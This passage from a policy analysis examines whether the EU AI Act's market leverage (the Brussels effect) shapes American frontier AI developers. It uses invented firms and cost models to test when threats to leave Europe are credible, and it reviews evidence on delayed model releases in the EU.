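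A developer considering breaking the rules faces a different calculation. Suppose finishing Tamarack's safety tests would delay its launch by a month and cost Northgate $100 million in sales. Skipping the tests would break Northgate's framework, but a $1 million penalty in California is much cheaper than the delay. In Europe, the fine could be three times the cost of the delay, and Northgate might have to withdraw the model and lose the sales anyway. Northgate will finish the tests if it expects the Commission to act.

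The two regimes differ in the EU's power to fine heavily and restrict a model, which matters more than their similar paperwork when a developer's interests conflict with the rules. But this power will influence Northgate only if it expects the Commission to act. By early December the Commission had not fined any developer or restricted any model under these rules, and a company that doubted it ever would might treat the EU's rules much as it treats California's. Congress could narrow the gap by letting the Commerce Secretary suspend dangerous models, as the FRONTIER Act proposes, a power that no state law provides. If Congress required only audits and incident reports, US paperwork would be more like the EU's, but US law would still provide no way to stop a release.

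## How access to the EU market gives Brussels leverage

The Commission can take a model off the market only in the EU, but its rules may also change how American developers treat their customers at home. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the Brussels effect. In *Exporting Standards* (Bradford 2014), she argues that market forces alone can turn EU standards into global ones, without a treaty or the consent of other governments. A foreign company changes its product to sell it in Europe, finds that one version is cheaper to make than two, and sells the European version everywhere.

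### Bradford's theory

A de facto Brussels effect occurs when companies follow EU rules outside the EU although no local law requires it. A de jure effect occurs when other governments copy the rules into their own law. Bradford expects the de facto effect to encourage the de jure one. A company that has already paid to meet an EU standard may lobby its own government to adopt it, so that domestic competitors that don't export must also pay to comply.

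Greenleaf complains in *EU AI Act* that people use the term "Brussels effect" loosely, and treats a law's own reach beyond the EU as separate. When Northgate tests Juniper because it sells the model in Lyon, it is obeying the AI Act. The de facto Brussels effect begins when customers in Chicago also get the tested version.

Bradford sets out five conditions:

- **Market size.** Giving up the EU market must cost the company more than complying.
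- **Regulatory capacity.** The EU must have the expertise to write and enforce the rules, and the power to punish companies that break them.
- **Strict rules.** The EU must ask for more than other governments do, because a company that meets the strictest rule usually meets the laxer ones too.
- **Inelastic targets.** The EU must regulate something that can't easily move away. Consumers mostly stay where they are, while investors can take their money elsewhere.
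- **Non-divisibility.** The company must find it impossible, or too expensive, to keep different standards in different markets.

In an interview with the Revue Européenne du Droit, Bradford called the conditions cumulative, so the effect can fail if even one is missing. The first four allow the EU to regulate foreign companies. Its rules spread to other countries only if the fifth holds as well.

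### The first four conditions

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung applied a version of this theory to the Commission's draft AI Act. Their remarks on general-purpose models were tentative because the draft had no specific rules for such models and the paper was published three months before ChatGPT came out.

The leverage that market size gives the EU over a company depends more on the EU's share of the company's sales than on the size of the EU's economy. Bradford gives the example of an EU law on recycling old cars. It had little effect on American carmakers, which sold virtually no cars in Europe, but Japanese and Korean carmakers with a strong presence there adapted to it.

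American technology companies are more like the Japanese carmakers. Zach Meyers of the Centre for European Reform writes in Competition Policy International's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025) that the EU accounts for about 30% of the world's services imports. Meta gets 22% of its revenue from Europe and Apple 24%, although these figures are weak evidence of what frontier developers earn there from their models.

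Meyers adds that a digital company can't make up for lost European sales elsewhere. A carmaker that loses its European customers can sell the cars in Brazil instead, but a social network already accepts every Brazilian who wants to join. This argument is weaker for frontier developers, because every answer from a large model takes expensive computing power, while serving one more user of a social network costs almost nothing. A developer short of chips could leave Europe and use the freed capacity to serve customers in other countries.

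The Commission has the legal power to exclude companies from the market, which Bradford considers essential to regulatory capacity. But it had barely used its powers over GPAI providers by early December 2026, and its AI safety unit is small.

The EU's rules are stricter than American ones in some respects but not all. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the United States was unlikely to pass stricter rules than the EU. They have been right about Congress so far, but Illinois requires annual audits and California requires published safety frameworks, both of which go beyond EU requirements. Bradford anticipated this kind of mixture. A company that can't separate its markets may follow the strictest rule on each point, and so do more than any single government requires.

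The EU may also be growing less willing to impose strict rules. The Digital Omnibus has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which Siegmann and Anderljung had expected to spread most easily.

The Act's targets are fairly inelastic, meaning that developers cannot easily avoid it by relocating. Northgate could move from Denver to Dubai and would still have to comply as long as it sold to Europeans. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, points out that users can switch AI models fairly easily, but switching does not avoid the Act's requirements if the new model's developer also has to comply.

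Models whose developers ignore the Act are a bigger problem. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found the required summary of training data from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, although DeepSeek, Alibaba and several others had recently released models. Some of these models have open weights, so a company in Lyon can download and run them itself. If complying made Juniper much more expensive, some of Northgate's European customers might switch to one of these models.

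### Does Europe need frontier firms of its own?

Meyers argues that the most important importers set the rules for cross-border trade. He is answering a common objection, which he attributes to *The Economist* among others, that Europe has too few large technology companies to have much influence. Northgate would lose the same $1 billion a year in European profit whether or not it had a rival in Paris. If anything, a country that buys a product from abroad has more influence over foreign producers than one that makes everything itself.

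Europe's lack of frontier firms does weaken its position in other ways. Fewer people in Europe have built a frontier model, so the AI Office has fewer experts to hire. Banning an American model would hurt European businesses that had no equally good replacement, so developers may doubt that the Commission would do it. Leaving the EU market is also less risky for a developer when there is no strong European rival to take over its customers. These are good reasons to think that Europe has less leverage than the size of its market suggests, but it still has some.

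### One version or two

Bradford distinguishes legal, technical and economic reasons why a company might not split its conduct by region. Two companies can't merge in America and stay separate in Europe, so the EU's refusal to let General Electric buy Honeywell for $42 billion ended the deal worldwide. Google found it technically difficult to isolate its data collection in Europe. Dow, a chemicals company, could have made different products for different markets, but found it cheaper to apply EU rules to everything it made.

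Other products are easy to split into regional versions. Film distributors gave DVDs region codes so they could vary prices, content and release dates. Bradford also warns that technical obstacles to splitting a product give companies a reason to get around them.

A chatbot is in some ways easier to adapt to different markets than a DVD. The developer can usually detect a user's approximate location and switch off a feature, apply a stricter filter or refuse access accordingly. It can also release the chatbot later in Europe, or write a licence that excludes Europeans. But all these versions normally share one set of weights, produced by one training run.

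Crum concludes that AI applications are "far from non-divisible", citing the researcher Alex Engler's observation that companies already design many phone apps for particular countries. Engler predicted only a limited Brussels effect in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. Both are probably right about applications, but the duties on GPAI providers apply to the underlying model. A hospital app can have different features in Lyon and Chicago while running on the same model.

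Splitting the model itself requires what Siegmann and Anderljung call "early forking", which means changing something fundamental early in development and then maintaining two versions. Gmeiner's master's thesis, *The Brussels Effect and the Limits of Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), notes that this is technically possible but costs more than keeping one version.

Siegmann and Anderljung describe the company's choice as two decisions: whether to stay in the EU, and whether to sell one version or two. The choice depends on three amounts:

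- P is the company's yearly profit from Europe, before the cost of the rule.
- S is the yearly cost of complying with a separate European version.
- W is the yearly cost of complying worldwide, including any sales lost elsewhere.

A company that obeys the law can apply an EU rule worldwide or only in Europe. It chooses whichever costs less, and leaves Europe if even that option costs more than the profit it makes there.

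For Northgate, P is $1 billion. Suppose an EU rule makes it leave many books out of Juniper's training data. Training a second model for Europe would cost $400 million a year. Using the smaller dataset for everyone would make Juniper slightly worse and reduce American sales by $150 million. Northgate therefore trains one model on the smaller dataset, and Americans get the European version. If leaving out the books would instead reduce American sales by $900 million, Northgate would train two models. If the second model cost $1.2 billion and the lost sales came to $1.5 billion, it would leave Europe.

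Non-divisibility therefore has a drawback for the Commission. Complying with a rule that a company can't confine to Europe may cost it money worldwide, while leaving Europe would cost it only its European profit. So the rules that could do the most to protect Americans may also be the most likely to drive a developer out of Europe.

### Which duties could stay in Europe?

Of four duties that Northgate has for Juniper, only incident reporting would be cheap to confine to Europe.

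Northgate can't evaluate Juniper for Europeans alone, because Americans use the same weights. If testers find that the model can help design a pathogen, Northgate will know this about its American product too. But it could still respond differently in each market. It could add a filter only for European users, although it might later have to explain that choice to an American jury. It could also launch Juniper in America in January and finish the tests in time for a European launch in June, which would leave Americans using an untested model for five months.

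Protection of the weights is even harder to split by region. A thief who copies Juniper from a badly guarded server in Ohio gets the same file as one who breaks into a data centre in Frankfurt, so guarding only the European copies would be almost pointless. But if Northgate kept a model out of Europe, the Act would give it little reason to guard that model well.

Having separate copyright policies for Europe and America would be expensive for Northgate because the policy affects what Juniper is trained on. Under Recital 106 of the Act, a provider should follow EU copyright rules wherever the training takes place, so Northgate can't avoid them by training Juniper in Denver. A filter could stop Juniper from reproducing protected books for European users, but it wouldn't undo the training on books whose owners had reserved their rights. Northgate would need a second model to use those books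 only for the American product.

Incident reports are different because Northgate can report a serious incident to the AI Office without telling the US government. Its incident-detection systems would probably cover all users, but American officials would learn what the systems had found only if another law required a report, someone leaked the findings, or Northgate chose to share them.

### Evidence from companies

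Supporters of the Brussels effect often point to a figure from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity that studies how companies use AI. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that 47% of the companies that cite the AI Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU.

The Foundation examined 2,973 companies. Only 13% had a formal AI governance framework, 53% of those cited the Act, and 47% of the companies citing it came from outside the EU. The number of companies behind the headline is therefore small:

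2,973 × 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.47 ≈ 96

This is about 3% of the sample. Roughly 34 of these non-EU companies (35%) are American, and many of those are healthcare or other firms that don't develop frontier models. The Foundation describes the effect as "not yet broad-based".

Hajdari's article first states that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it, but later explains that the Act also applies to foreign companies whose AI systems are used in the EU. A Californian company that mentions the Act may therefore just be describing a law it has to obey. The figures also include no comparison from before the Act, so they can't show that it changed what any company does. Non-EU companies that cite the Act do better than EU companies on basics such as board oversight, but perhaps careful companies are more likely to mention it.

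The Foundation also lists Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI as having voluntarily aligned with parts of the Code of Practice. This evidence is more relevant to frontier models, but a signature shows only what a developer has promised the Commission. The developer may treat models it doesn't sell in Europe differently.

For *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 related documents from 11 developers in five countries, up to August 2025. They found 3,463 edits to individual sentences between consecutive versions. Only one developer, Mistral, explicitly mentioned the AI Act, in a supplementary document.

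The EU's 2016 General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had left many more traces. Five developers, including China's DeepSeek, used its term "data controller", and several had changed "personal information" to its term "personal data".

The near-absence of the AI Act from these privacy policies is weak evidence against a Brussels effect. The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI began to apply on 2 August 2025, just as the data ended, and they don't require developers to rewrite their privacy policies. A developer could have overhauled its security because of the Act without mentioning it in its privacy policy.

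The study is more informative about divisibility, meaning whether developers can treat European users differently from others. OpenAI has a separate privacy policy for Europe, and xAI moved its section on European privacy rights into an addendum. Although the GDPR is the standard example of the Brussels effect in technology, developers made some of their privacy promises only to Europeans.

Enforcement may also have mattered. OpenAI added explanations of its legal grounds for using data one month after Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023. xAI added a section for Europe nearly three months after Ireland's data protection authority took X to court over the training of Grok. Tao and colleagues treat these as correlations, and other events could explain the changes, but a dispute with a regulator is a more plausible cause than a law not yet enforced.

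The public summaries of training data are a more direct sign of the AI Act's influence, because the Act requires them and people anywhere can read them online. When the Commission's enforcement powers began, the AI Accountability Lab had assessed 39 summaries and counted another 20 as missing, about a third of those it was looking for, even though writing a summary costs far less than testing a frontier model.

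### Did American frameworks and laws copy the Code?

Developers' safety frameworks resemble what the Code requires, but the main ones predate it. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. The Code came out in July 2025, so at least the basic idea of a framework probably came from the companies.

The Code may still have changed the details. To show this, a researcher could compare each developer's framework before and after July 2025 and look for changes that match the Code. California passed SB 53 only two months later, so changes that match both would be weak evidence of the Code's influence. Stronger evidence would be a developer adopting a measure found only in the Code and applying it to a model that it doesn't sell in Europe.

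The state laws also seem to draw mostly on American sources. California's legislature passed SB 1047 before the Code existed, and the three state laws use the same computing threshold as Biden's executive order, not the EU's lower one.

Illinois's SB 3444 shows clearer European influence because it refers directly to the EU's safety requirements. But it is only a bill, and the law Illinois passed, SB 315, takes a different approach.

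Siegmann and Anderljung identify four ways in which EU rules could become law elsewhere:

- Governments may copy EU rules because they expect them to work well.
- The EU may promote its rules in international organisations and negotiations.
- Companies that already follow EU rules may lobby for them at home.
- The EU may use trade rules or other economic pressure.

Anu Bradford argues that companies that already follow EU rules worldwide (the de facto effect) lobby their own governments to adopt similar rules (the de jure effect). "The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence", a 2022 paper by Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, found that researchers had demonstrated such lobbying for only one EU regulation, an environmental management scheme. This is a problem for Bradford's account. The paper considered it plausible that US states such as California would copy EU AI rules, but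 much less likely that the federal government would.

Few national governments have copied the AI Act, according to *Burying the Brussels Effect*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA. It identified Peru, which has two AI laws that echo the Act, and found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar ones.

American constitutional law may be another obstacle. Gmeiner argues that if Congress adopted some of the Act's duties, they would probably conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A company that chooses to follow the same rules in the US doesn't raise this problem, because no American official has forced it to. EU rules could therefore spread through companies even where lawmakers couldn't copy them.

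### Persisting, fading or learning

*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, argues that the effect persists because companies need access to the European market, face large fines, and may find separate AI governance systems for each region too complex and risky. The last argument is plausible for a developer's internal procedures, since Northgate would save little by having separate risk committees for Europe and America. But the article's main evidence is the Thomson Reuters Foundation's data.

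Mok argues in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* that the effect has weakened. Governments now treat AI as a matter of national competition, and many want their own AI companies, their own data rules and models trained on their own languages. Companies and officials in Europe also complain that the AI Act is too burdensome. These are good reasons why other governments might not copy the Act, but they don't explain why an American developer would stop caring about European customers, so Mok's argument is more convincing about the de jure effect than the de facto one.

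Meyers takes a position between these two. He expects the effect to last as long as the EU passes sensible laws, and he thinks a lot depends on what users notice. A company looks bad if it denies Americans an improvement that an EU rule gives Europeans, but it has a reason to limit the changes to Europe if the rule annoys users. Microsoft, for example, made a version of Windows without its media player after EU antitrust action, but limited the change to Europe. On this argument, a developer might well use stronger security for its model weights everywhere, since users would hardly notice, but limit an irritating filter to Europeans.

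Crum rejects the view that the EU sets the world's rules and prefers a theory called experimentalist governance, in which regulators facing the same uncertain problem try different solutions, watch each other's results and copy what works. The AI Act fits this theory because it leaves many standards open, and companies and outside experts help write the codes of practice. Crum sees the two theories as points on a spectrum, so evidence for one doesn't completely refute the other.

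His theory explains the origin of the rules for frontier models better than Bradford's does. American companies wrote the first safety frameworks, and the Code and California's SB 53 then turned similar ideas into more formal requirements. Illinois has added annual audits, which the EU could copy.

Probably only about a dozen developers have trained models above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the Commission can deal with them directly, much as it does with the largest online platforms. This makes Crum less convincing about the market. He expects AI to be more fragmented than social media, with many companies adapting models for particular uses, but that may happen only with applications.

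Unlike mutual learning, the need for access to the EU market explains why a company would follow a rule it dislikes. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but it still has to satisfy the European Commission that it complies with the AI Act, because the alternatives are a fine or the loss of its European users.

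## When a threat to leave the EU is credible

A developer that dislikes an EU rule can threaten to leave Europe unless the Commission gives way. The threat is credible if, once the Commission has refused, the developer would be better off leaving than backing down.

### Threats, warnings and bluffs

Larkspur Systems, the invented Seattle developer, now sells its models in Europe. It announces that it will leave if the Commission enforces a new testing rule. The Commission either drops the rule or enforces it. If the Commission enforces it, Larkspur either complies or leaves.

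The outcome depends on Larkspur's last decision, which is whether to comply or leave. If complying costs $200 million a year and leaving costs $1 billion, Larkspur will comply whatever it announced earlier, and a Commission that knows these figures can ignore the threat. If complying costs $2 billion instead, Larkspur will leave.

Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) is largely about threats that people would rather not carry out. To be believed, they have to ensure that backing down would hurt them. Larkspur could do this by closing its Dublin office or signing contracts that promise its European computing capacity to American customers. It might also leave at a loss so that the next government it threatens will believe it. But the Commission has a similar reason to refuse to give in, since other developers would copy a threat that worked.

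A warning that compliance is impossible is different from a threat, because the developer isn't choosing to leave. If a rule required Larkspur to remove every trace of one novel from a finished model, and nobody knew how, Larkspur would have to withdraw the model even if it wanted to stay. But developers often say "impossible" when they mean "expensive", which makes the warning a threat. The Commission should therefore check whether the warning is true, for example by asking independent engineers or seeing whether other developers manage to comply.

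A bluff can work when the Commission doesn't know the developer's costs. Let q be the Commission's estimate of the chance that Larkspur would really leave, R the rule's value to Europe if Larkspur stays and complies, and D the damage to Europe if it leaves. The Commission does better by giving way if:

q × D > (1 − q) × R

When D is €10 billion and R is €1 billion, the Commission should give way if it thinks the chance that Larkspur would really leave is above 1 in 11. Larkspur can therefore win even if the Commission thinks the threat is probably a bluff. Bluffing would be harder if the Commission knew more about Larkspur's European business.

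### The decision rule

Larkspur should stay in the EU if:

P + L ≥ C + G + F

All five terms are yearly amounts:

- **P** is its profit from EU customers, before the cost of complying with the AI rules.
- **L** is the profit it would lose outside the EU by leaving, for example from an American bank that wants the same model in its Frankfurt office.
- **C** is the cost of complying within the EU, such as staff, tests, paperwork and delayed launches.
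- **G** is the cost of changes that EU rules force it to make worldwide.
- **F** is the expected fines if it stays, meaning the chance of a fine multiplied by its likely size.

P should be the revenue a developer would lose by leaving Europe, minus only the costs it would avoid. This matters when a developer loses money overall. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025, according to leaked accounts cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If OpenAI allocated that loss across its customers, Europe would look unprofitable, and so might every other region. But OpenAI wouldn't recover the cost of training its models by leaving Europe.

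The rules themselves can also shrink P. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that if compliance makes a product more expensive or worse, and customers are sensitive to this, the European market gets smaller and companies become more willing to leave it.

Similarly, C and G should include only costs that Larkspur would save by leaving. California already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks, so Larkspur would still pay for much of that work after leaving the EU. As American states pass more such laws, Larkspur would save less by leaving.

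Leaving also doesn't cancel fines for breaches a developer committed while it was in the market. The Commission has at least five years to impose a fine, so F covers only future breaches. The Commission might struggle to collect a fine for past breaches from a firm with no property in Europe, which gives such a firm a small extra reason to leave. A developer that has European data centres and is owed money by European customers would find it harder to avoid paying.

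Larkspur's threat to leave is weaker if its rivals stay. It may lose its European customers for years, whereas if every developer left together, those customers would have few good alternatives and Larkspur could hope to get them back when it returned. The Commission also has less to fear if rivals stay, because Europeans can use another model. Nagrath puts American chatbots at more than 95% of European chatbot traffic, so many of Larkspur's users would probably switch to another American company.

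Business customers can switch too. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, notes that businesses often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new models come out. It gives the example of Spellbook, a maker of contract-review software that moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market.

The rule assumes that a developer cares only about money, which may not be true. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a public benefit, the responsible development of advanced AI. Anthropic might therefore accept an expensive safety rule it agreed with, or leave the EU over one it thought harmful. After the share sale, a company set up by its founders will have 50.1% of the votes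 on most matters that go to stockholders, and an independent trust will be able to elect a majority of the board, so ordinary shareholders would have little power to stop an unprofitable exit.

### Published figures on users, revenue and costs

The best public evidence on European users comes from the Digital Services Act, which requires online services to publish their monthly user numbers in the EU. ChatGPT's search feature had 11.2 million monthly users in the six months to October 2024 and 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025 (Gülen 2025, *ChatGPT search hits 41 million monthly active users in Europe*). The count had reached 120.4 million by October 2025 (Agence Europe, *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*) and 159.1 million in the six months to March 2026 (Search Engine Journal). OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives about 185.6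 million for the six months to September 2026.

OpenAI has no obvious reason to exaggerate these numbers, since stricter duties apply above 45 million users. The Commission placed ChatGPT under those duties on 31 August (Schumacher 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). But the numbers cover only the search feature and don't separate paying users from free ones. OpenAI also warns against using them for any purpose other than the Digital Services Act. They are good evidence that ChatGPT is popular in Europe, but not a reliable guide to what OpenAI earns there.

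In September 2025, nearly 80% of consumer use of Anthropic's Claude models came from outside the United States, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). But the United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's 2025 sales of almost $4.6 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). All other countries therefore brought in a little over a third, or roughly $1.6 billion. The EU's share must be smaller, because that total also covers Britain, Japan and India.

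OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, so it may not publish a prospectus with audited regional sales for some time. The annual reports of older companies are a rough substitute. Meta and Apple get a little under a quarter of their revenue from Europe, according to figures in Competition Policy International, but Meta mostly sells advertising and Apple mostly sells phones.

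The profit on European sales is even harder to work out. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Sacra. That leaves about 43% of revenue before other costs. Some of the computing was for training and other work besides serving customers, which would continue if Anthropic left Europe, so not all of it should be counted against European sales. But Anthropic also pays the cloud companies that resell its models. Reuters calculated that they kept about 16 cents of every dollar of those sales in 2025.

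The profit a developer would lose by leaving also depends on how scarce chips are, so threats to leave are more credible during a chip shortage than during a glut. Anthropic spent $5 billion on unusually expensive short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026. A developer in that position could leave Europe and cancel its most expensive capacity. If demand later fell and the developer had spare chips it still had to pay for, turning customers away would save it little. Anthropic has about $895 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, which Sacra says are mostly for computing, with $69.8 billion due in the year after September 2026.

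The evidence is weakest on compliance costs. Nagrath writes that American firms face "significant compliance costs", but her figures for Microsoft concern fines and revenue, not the cost of testing or documenting a model. She also wants the EU to simplify its rules, so she has a reason to stress the burden. Developers know their own costs best, but they benefit from exaggerating them to regulators. It is therefore safer to calculate how high C would have to be for a developer to gain by leaving, and then ask whether compliance could plausibly cost that much.

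### A firm with $20 billion in turnover

Larkspur has a worldwide turnover of $20 billion. Every input in the table is an assumption. In the central case, the EU accounts for 15% of turnover, since American developers seem to earn most of their money at home, and half of Larkspur's European revenue is profit that it would lose by leaving.

| Assumption | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU share of turnover | 8% | 15% | 25% |
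| EU revenue | $1.6bn | $3bn | $5bn |
| Share of that revenue that is profit | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| P: EU profit | $0.48bn | $1.5bn | $3bn |
| L: profit lost elsewhere | $0 | $0.3bn | $0.6bn |
| G: worldwide changes | $0.2bn | $0.2bn | $0.2bn |
| F: expected fines | $0.03bn | $0.03bn | $0.03bn |
| **Compliance cost above which leaving pays** | **$0.25bn** | **$1.57bn** | **$3.37bn** |

The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or $600 million. The table assumes a 10% chance each year of a fine at half the maximum:

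F = 0.10 × $300 million = $30 million

In the central case, leaving pays only if compliance costs more than:

C = $1.5bn + $0.3bn − $0.2bn − $0.03bn = $1.57bn a year

That is more than half of Larkspur's European revenue. It would pay for about 3,100 compliance employees if each cost $500,000 a year. Tests and outside evaluators also cost money, but the AI Act's present duties seem unlikely to cost this much in total. Even if Larkspur expected the maximum fine every year, it would be better off leaving only if compliance cost more than $1 billion.

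The Commission could also take a model off the market, which should make Europe worth a little less to Larkspur. A 5% chance of losing a whole year's European profit would lower P by $75 million. But a developer gains little by leaving just because the Commission might later force it out.

In the low case, by contrast, Larkspur earns little in Europe, could use many of its European chips elsewhere, and has no customers outside Europe who would mind if it left. It should leave once compliance costs more than $250 million a year, roughly the cost of 500 employees. A few expensive evaluations and some long delays might push costs past that. So the Commission can't assume that every developer with $20 billion in turnover is bluffing, and it needs to know how much of that turnover depends on Europe.

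These calculations cover a single year, but a growing market is worth more than this year's profit. The number of Europeans using ChatGPT's search feature more than quadrupled between the counts for March 2025 and September 2026. A developer that expects similar growth might accept several years of losses in Europe to keep its customers. Many compliance costs, such as the cost of testing a new model, barely rise with the number of users, so the threat to leave becomes less credible as the European business grows.

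### Withholding one product

Larkspur has also built Heron, a music generator with a separate model. Assume that Heron would bring in $40 million a year in Europe, of which $20 million would be profit. Complying would cost $60 million, mostly to find out which recordings are in the training data and whether their owners have reserved their rights. Assume also a 5% chance each year of a $300 million fine, which adds an expected cost of $15 million a year. Withholding Heron from Europe wouldn't lose Larkspur any business elsewhere, and the rules wouldn't require it to change Heron worldwide.

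Launching Heron in Europe would earn Larkspur $20 million a year and cost it $75 million. Withholding it would save $55 million a year without affecting the rest of Larkspur's European business, so the threat is credible. It would be credible even if compliance for Heron cost only $6 million a year, because the break-even point is $5 million.

The cap on fines depends on the whole company's turnover, which makes small products look riskier than they otherwise would. Heron could expose Larkspur to a fine of up to $600 million, 15 times Heron's European revenue. Nagrath's complaint about turnover-based fines is more persuasive here than for a company's main product. However, fines have to be proportionate, so a $300 million fine over a small music generator is unlikely. Even with no risk of a fine, Larkspur would save $40 million by keeping Heron out of the EU.

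A credible threat to withhold a product may still give the developer little leverage. The Commission might be willing to let Europeans do without Heron. It would have more reason to negotiate over a free product that millions of people valued, because those users could lose far more than the developer earned from them.

If Larkspur withheld its best model while competitors sold theirs, European businesses would have a good reason to switch. If they took a third of Larkspur's European profit with them, the company would lose $500 million a year. Delaying the model by a month would cost much less, so a threat of a short delay is more believable than a threat never to launch.

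### An open-weight model

Suppose a developer called Larkspur trains Wren, a model above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and publishes its weights for anyone to download. Larkspur earns $10 million a year in Europe by hosting Wren for customers who don't want to run it themselves. Complying with the extra duties for systemic risk costs $40 million. Larkspur could save money by refusing to host Wren in Europe and writing a licence that forbids Europeans to use it.

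Direct revenue understates Wren's value, though. Developers often publish weights because they want programmers everywhere to build on their model. If European programmers build on a rival's model instead, Wren may have fewer tools and improvements in America too. This loss belongs in L, and Larkspur should comply if the loss exceeds $30 million a year. That is perfectly possible, but hard for the Commission to check from Larkspur's accounts.

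Excluding Europe would also be hard to enforce. People in Europe could still get copies of Wren, and other companies could build it into their products. According to Sacra, for example, the maker of the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. Larkspur might therefore formally leave Europe while its model stayed in use there. That would be bad for the Commission, because Europeans would run the model without the tests and incident reports that the rules were supposed to provide.

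### A model sold mainly to multinationals

A developer whose customers are large international companies may find it much harder to leave the EU. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, Anthropic earns at least $100,000 a year per company from more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and from more than 30% of the Global 2000, a worldwide list of large companies. Many of these customers presumably have staff in Europe.

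Suppose that Larkspur gets $8 billion of its $17 billion in non-EU revenue from multinationals with European offices. If it leaves, customers accounting for 30% of that $8 billion switch to a rival so that their staff can use the same model everywhere. Larkspur then loses $2.4 billion in non-EU revenue and, at the same 50% margin, $1.2 billion in profit. This raises L from $0.3 billion to $1.2 billion, and leaving pays only if compliance costs more than $2.47 billion a year.

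Regional sales figures can understate how much a developer depends on the EU market. If a bank in New York buys a model for all its offices, its payment may count as American revenue even though many of the users are in Frankfurt. A developer with modest recorded European sales could therefore lose a lot of revenue by leaving the EU.

A few large customers might determine whether a threat to leave is credible. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about 5% each on average. For Larkspur, a customer of that size would be worth $1 billion in revenue and $500 million in profit. If that customer insisted on having the same model in Europe, losing it would add more to the cost of leaving than the central case allows for all lost business outside Europe.

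But multinationals may be more flexible than this. They already use different software in China, and many buy models from more than one developer. A bank could keep Larkspur's model in New York and use a competitor's in Frankfurt. In that case L might be close to zero. The best evidence would be the contracts, especially whether large customers can cancel if the model becomes unavailable in one region.

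### A rule that requires changes to training

A rule about training could make a threat to leave the EU credible even for a firm with a large European business, because developers normally sell the same trained model everywhere. Suppose a new rule bars Larkspur from training on many scientific papers, which makes its model worse at chemistry for all its users.

In the central case, staying is worth $1.8 billion a year before the costs of the rules. If ordinary compliance costs $300 million, and the other worldwide changes still cost $200 million and expected fines $30 million, staying is worth $1.27 billion. At a 50% margin, Larkspur would lose that much profit if its sales outside Europe fell by $2.54 billion, or about 15%. If it expected selling the weaker model everywhere to reduce those sales by more than that, it should leave the EU instead.

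Larkspur could also train a second model for Europe. If this cost $800 million a year, Larkspur would make $470 million a year more by staying than by leaving. Its threat to leave would be credible only if the second model and the worldwide loss of sales would each cost more than $1.27 billion a year.

Larkspur's loss of sales depends on what other developers do. If they all stay in Europe and stop using the same papers, their models will also get worse, and Larkspur's American customers will have little reason to switch. If one rival leaves Europe and keeps training on the papers, it may offer the best chemistry model in America and take Larkspur's customers there. Larkspur would then have more reason to leave as well, so a threat to leave that wasn't credible while every developer stayed could become credible after one has left.

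## What developers did after threatening to leave

Several developers have said they might leave Europe over a rule, and many products have reached Europeans late. But no major American developer of frontier models seems to have left the EU altogether, so nearly all the evidence is about partial withdrawal.

### A count of 375 releases

The best systematic evidence is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared each model's availability in the EU and the UK with that in the United States. Where a model came late or not at all, they used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

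The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the 375 releases in the EU (about 41) and 7% in the UK (about 26). These add up to roughly the study's total of 68 cases, so the total seems to include a model twice if it was affected in both places. The number of separate models was therefore probably smaller.

GovAI tentatively identifies regulation as the main cause, though not necessarily the only one, in 56 of the 68 cases (82%). Nine had mainly other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, limited language support or a product that wasn't ready. Three cases fit neither group.

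Data protection law seems to have been the main regulatory barrier, especially where developers wanted to train models on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video had more trouble than text models, perhaps because a face or a voice can identify someone. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, though they cautioned that its enforcement could still create barriers later.

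GovAI's study counted releases, not how many people or businesses used AI, so Markeviciute goes further than the study when she writes in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that data protection rules are "stalling AI adoption". She makes a better point about copyright. The EU is reviewing its copyright rules, including those in the AI Act, and a strict outcome could cause delays of a kind the study's data barely cover.

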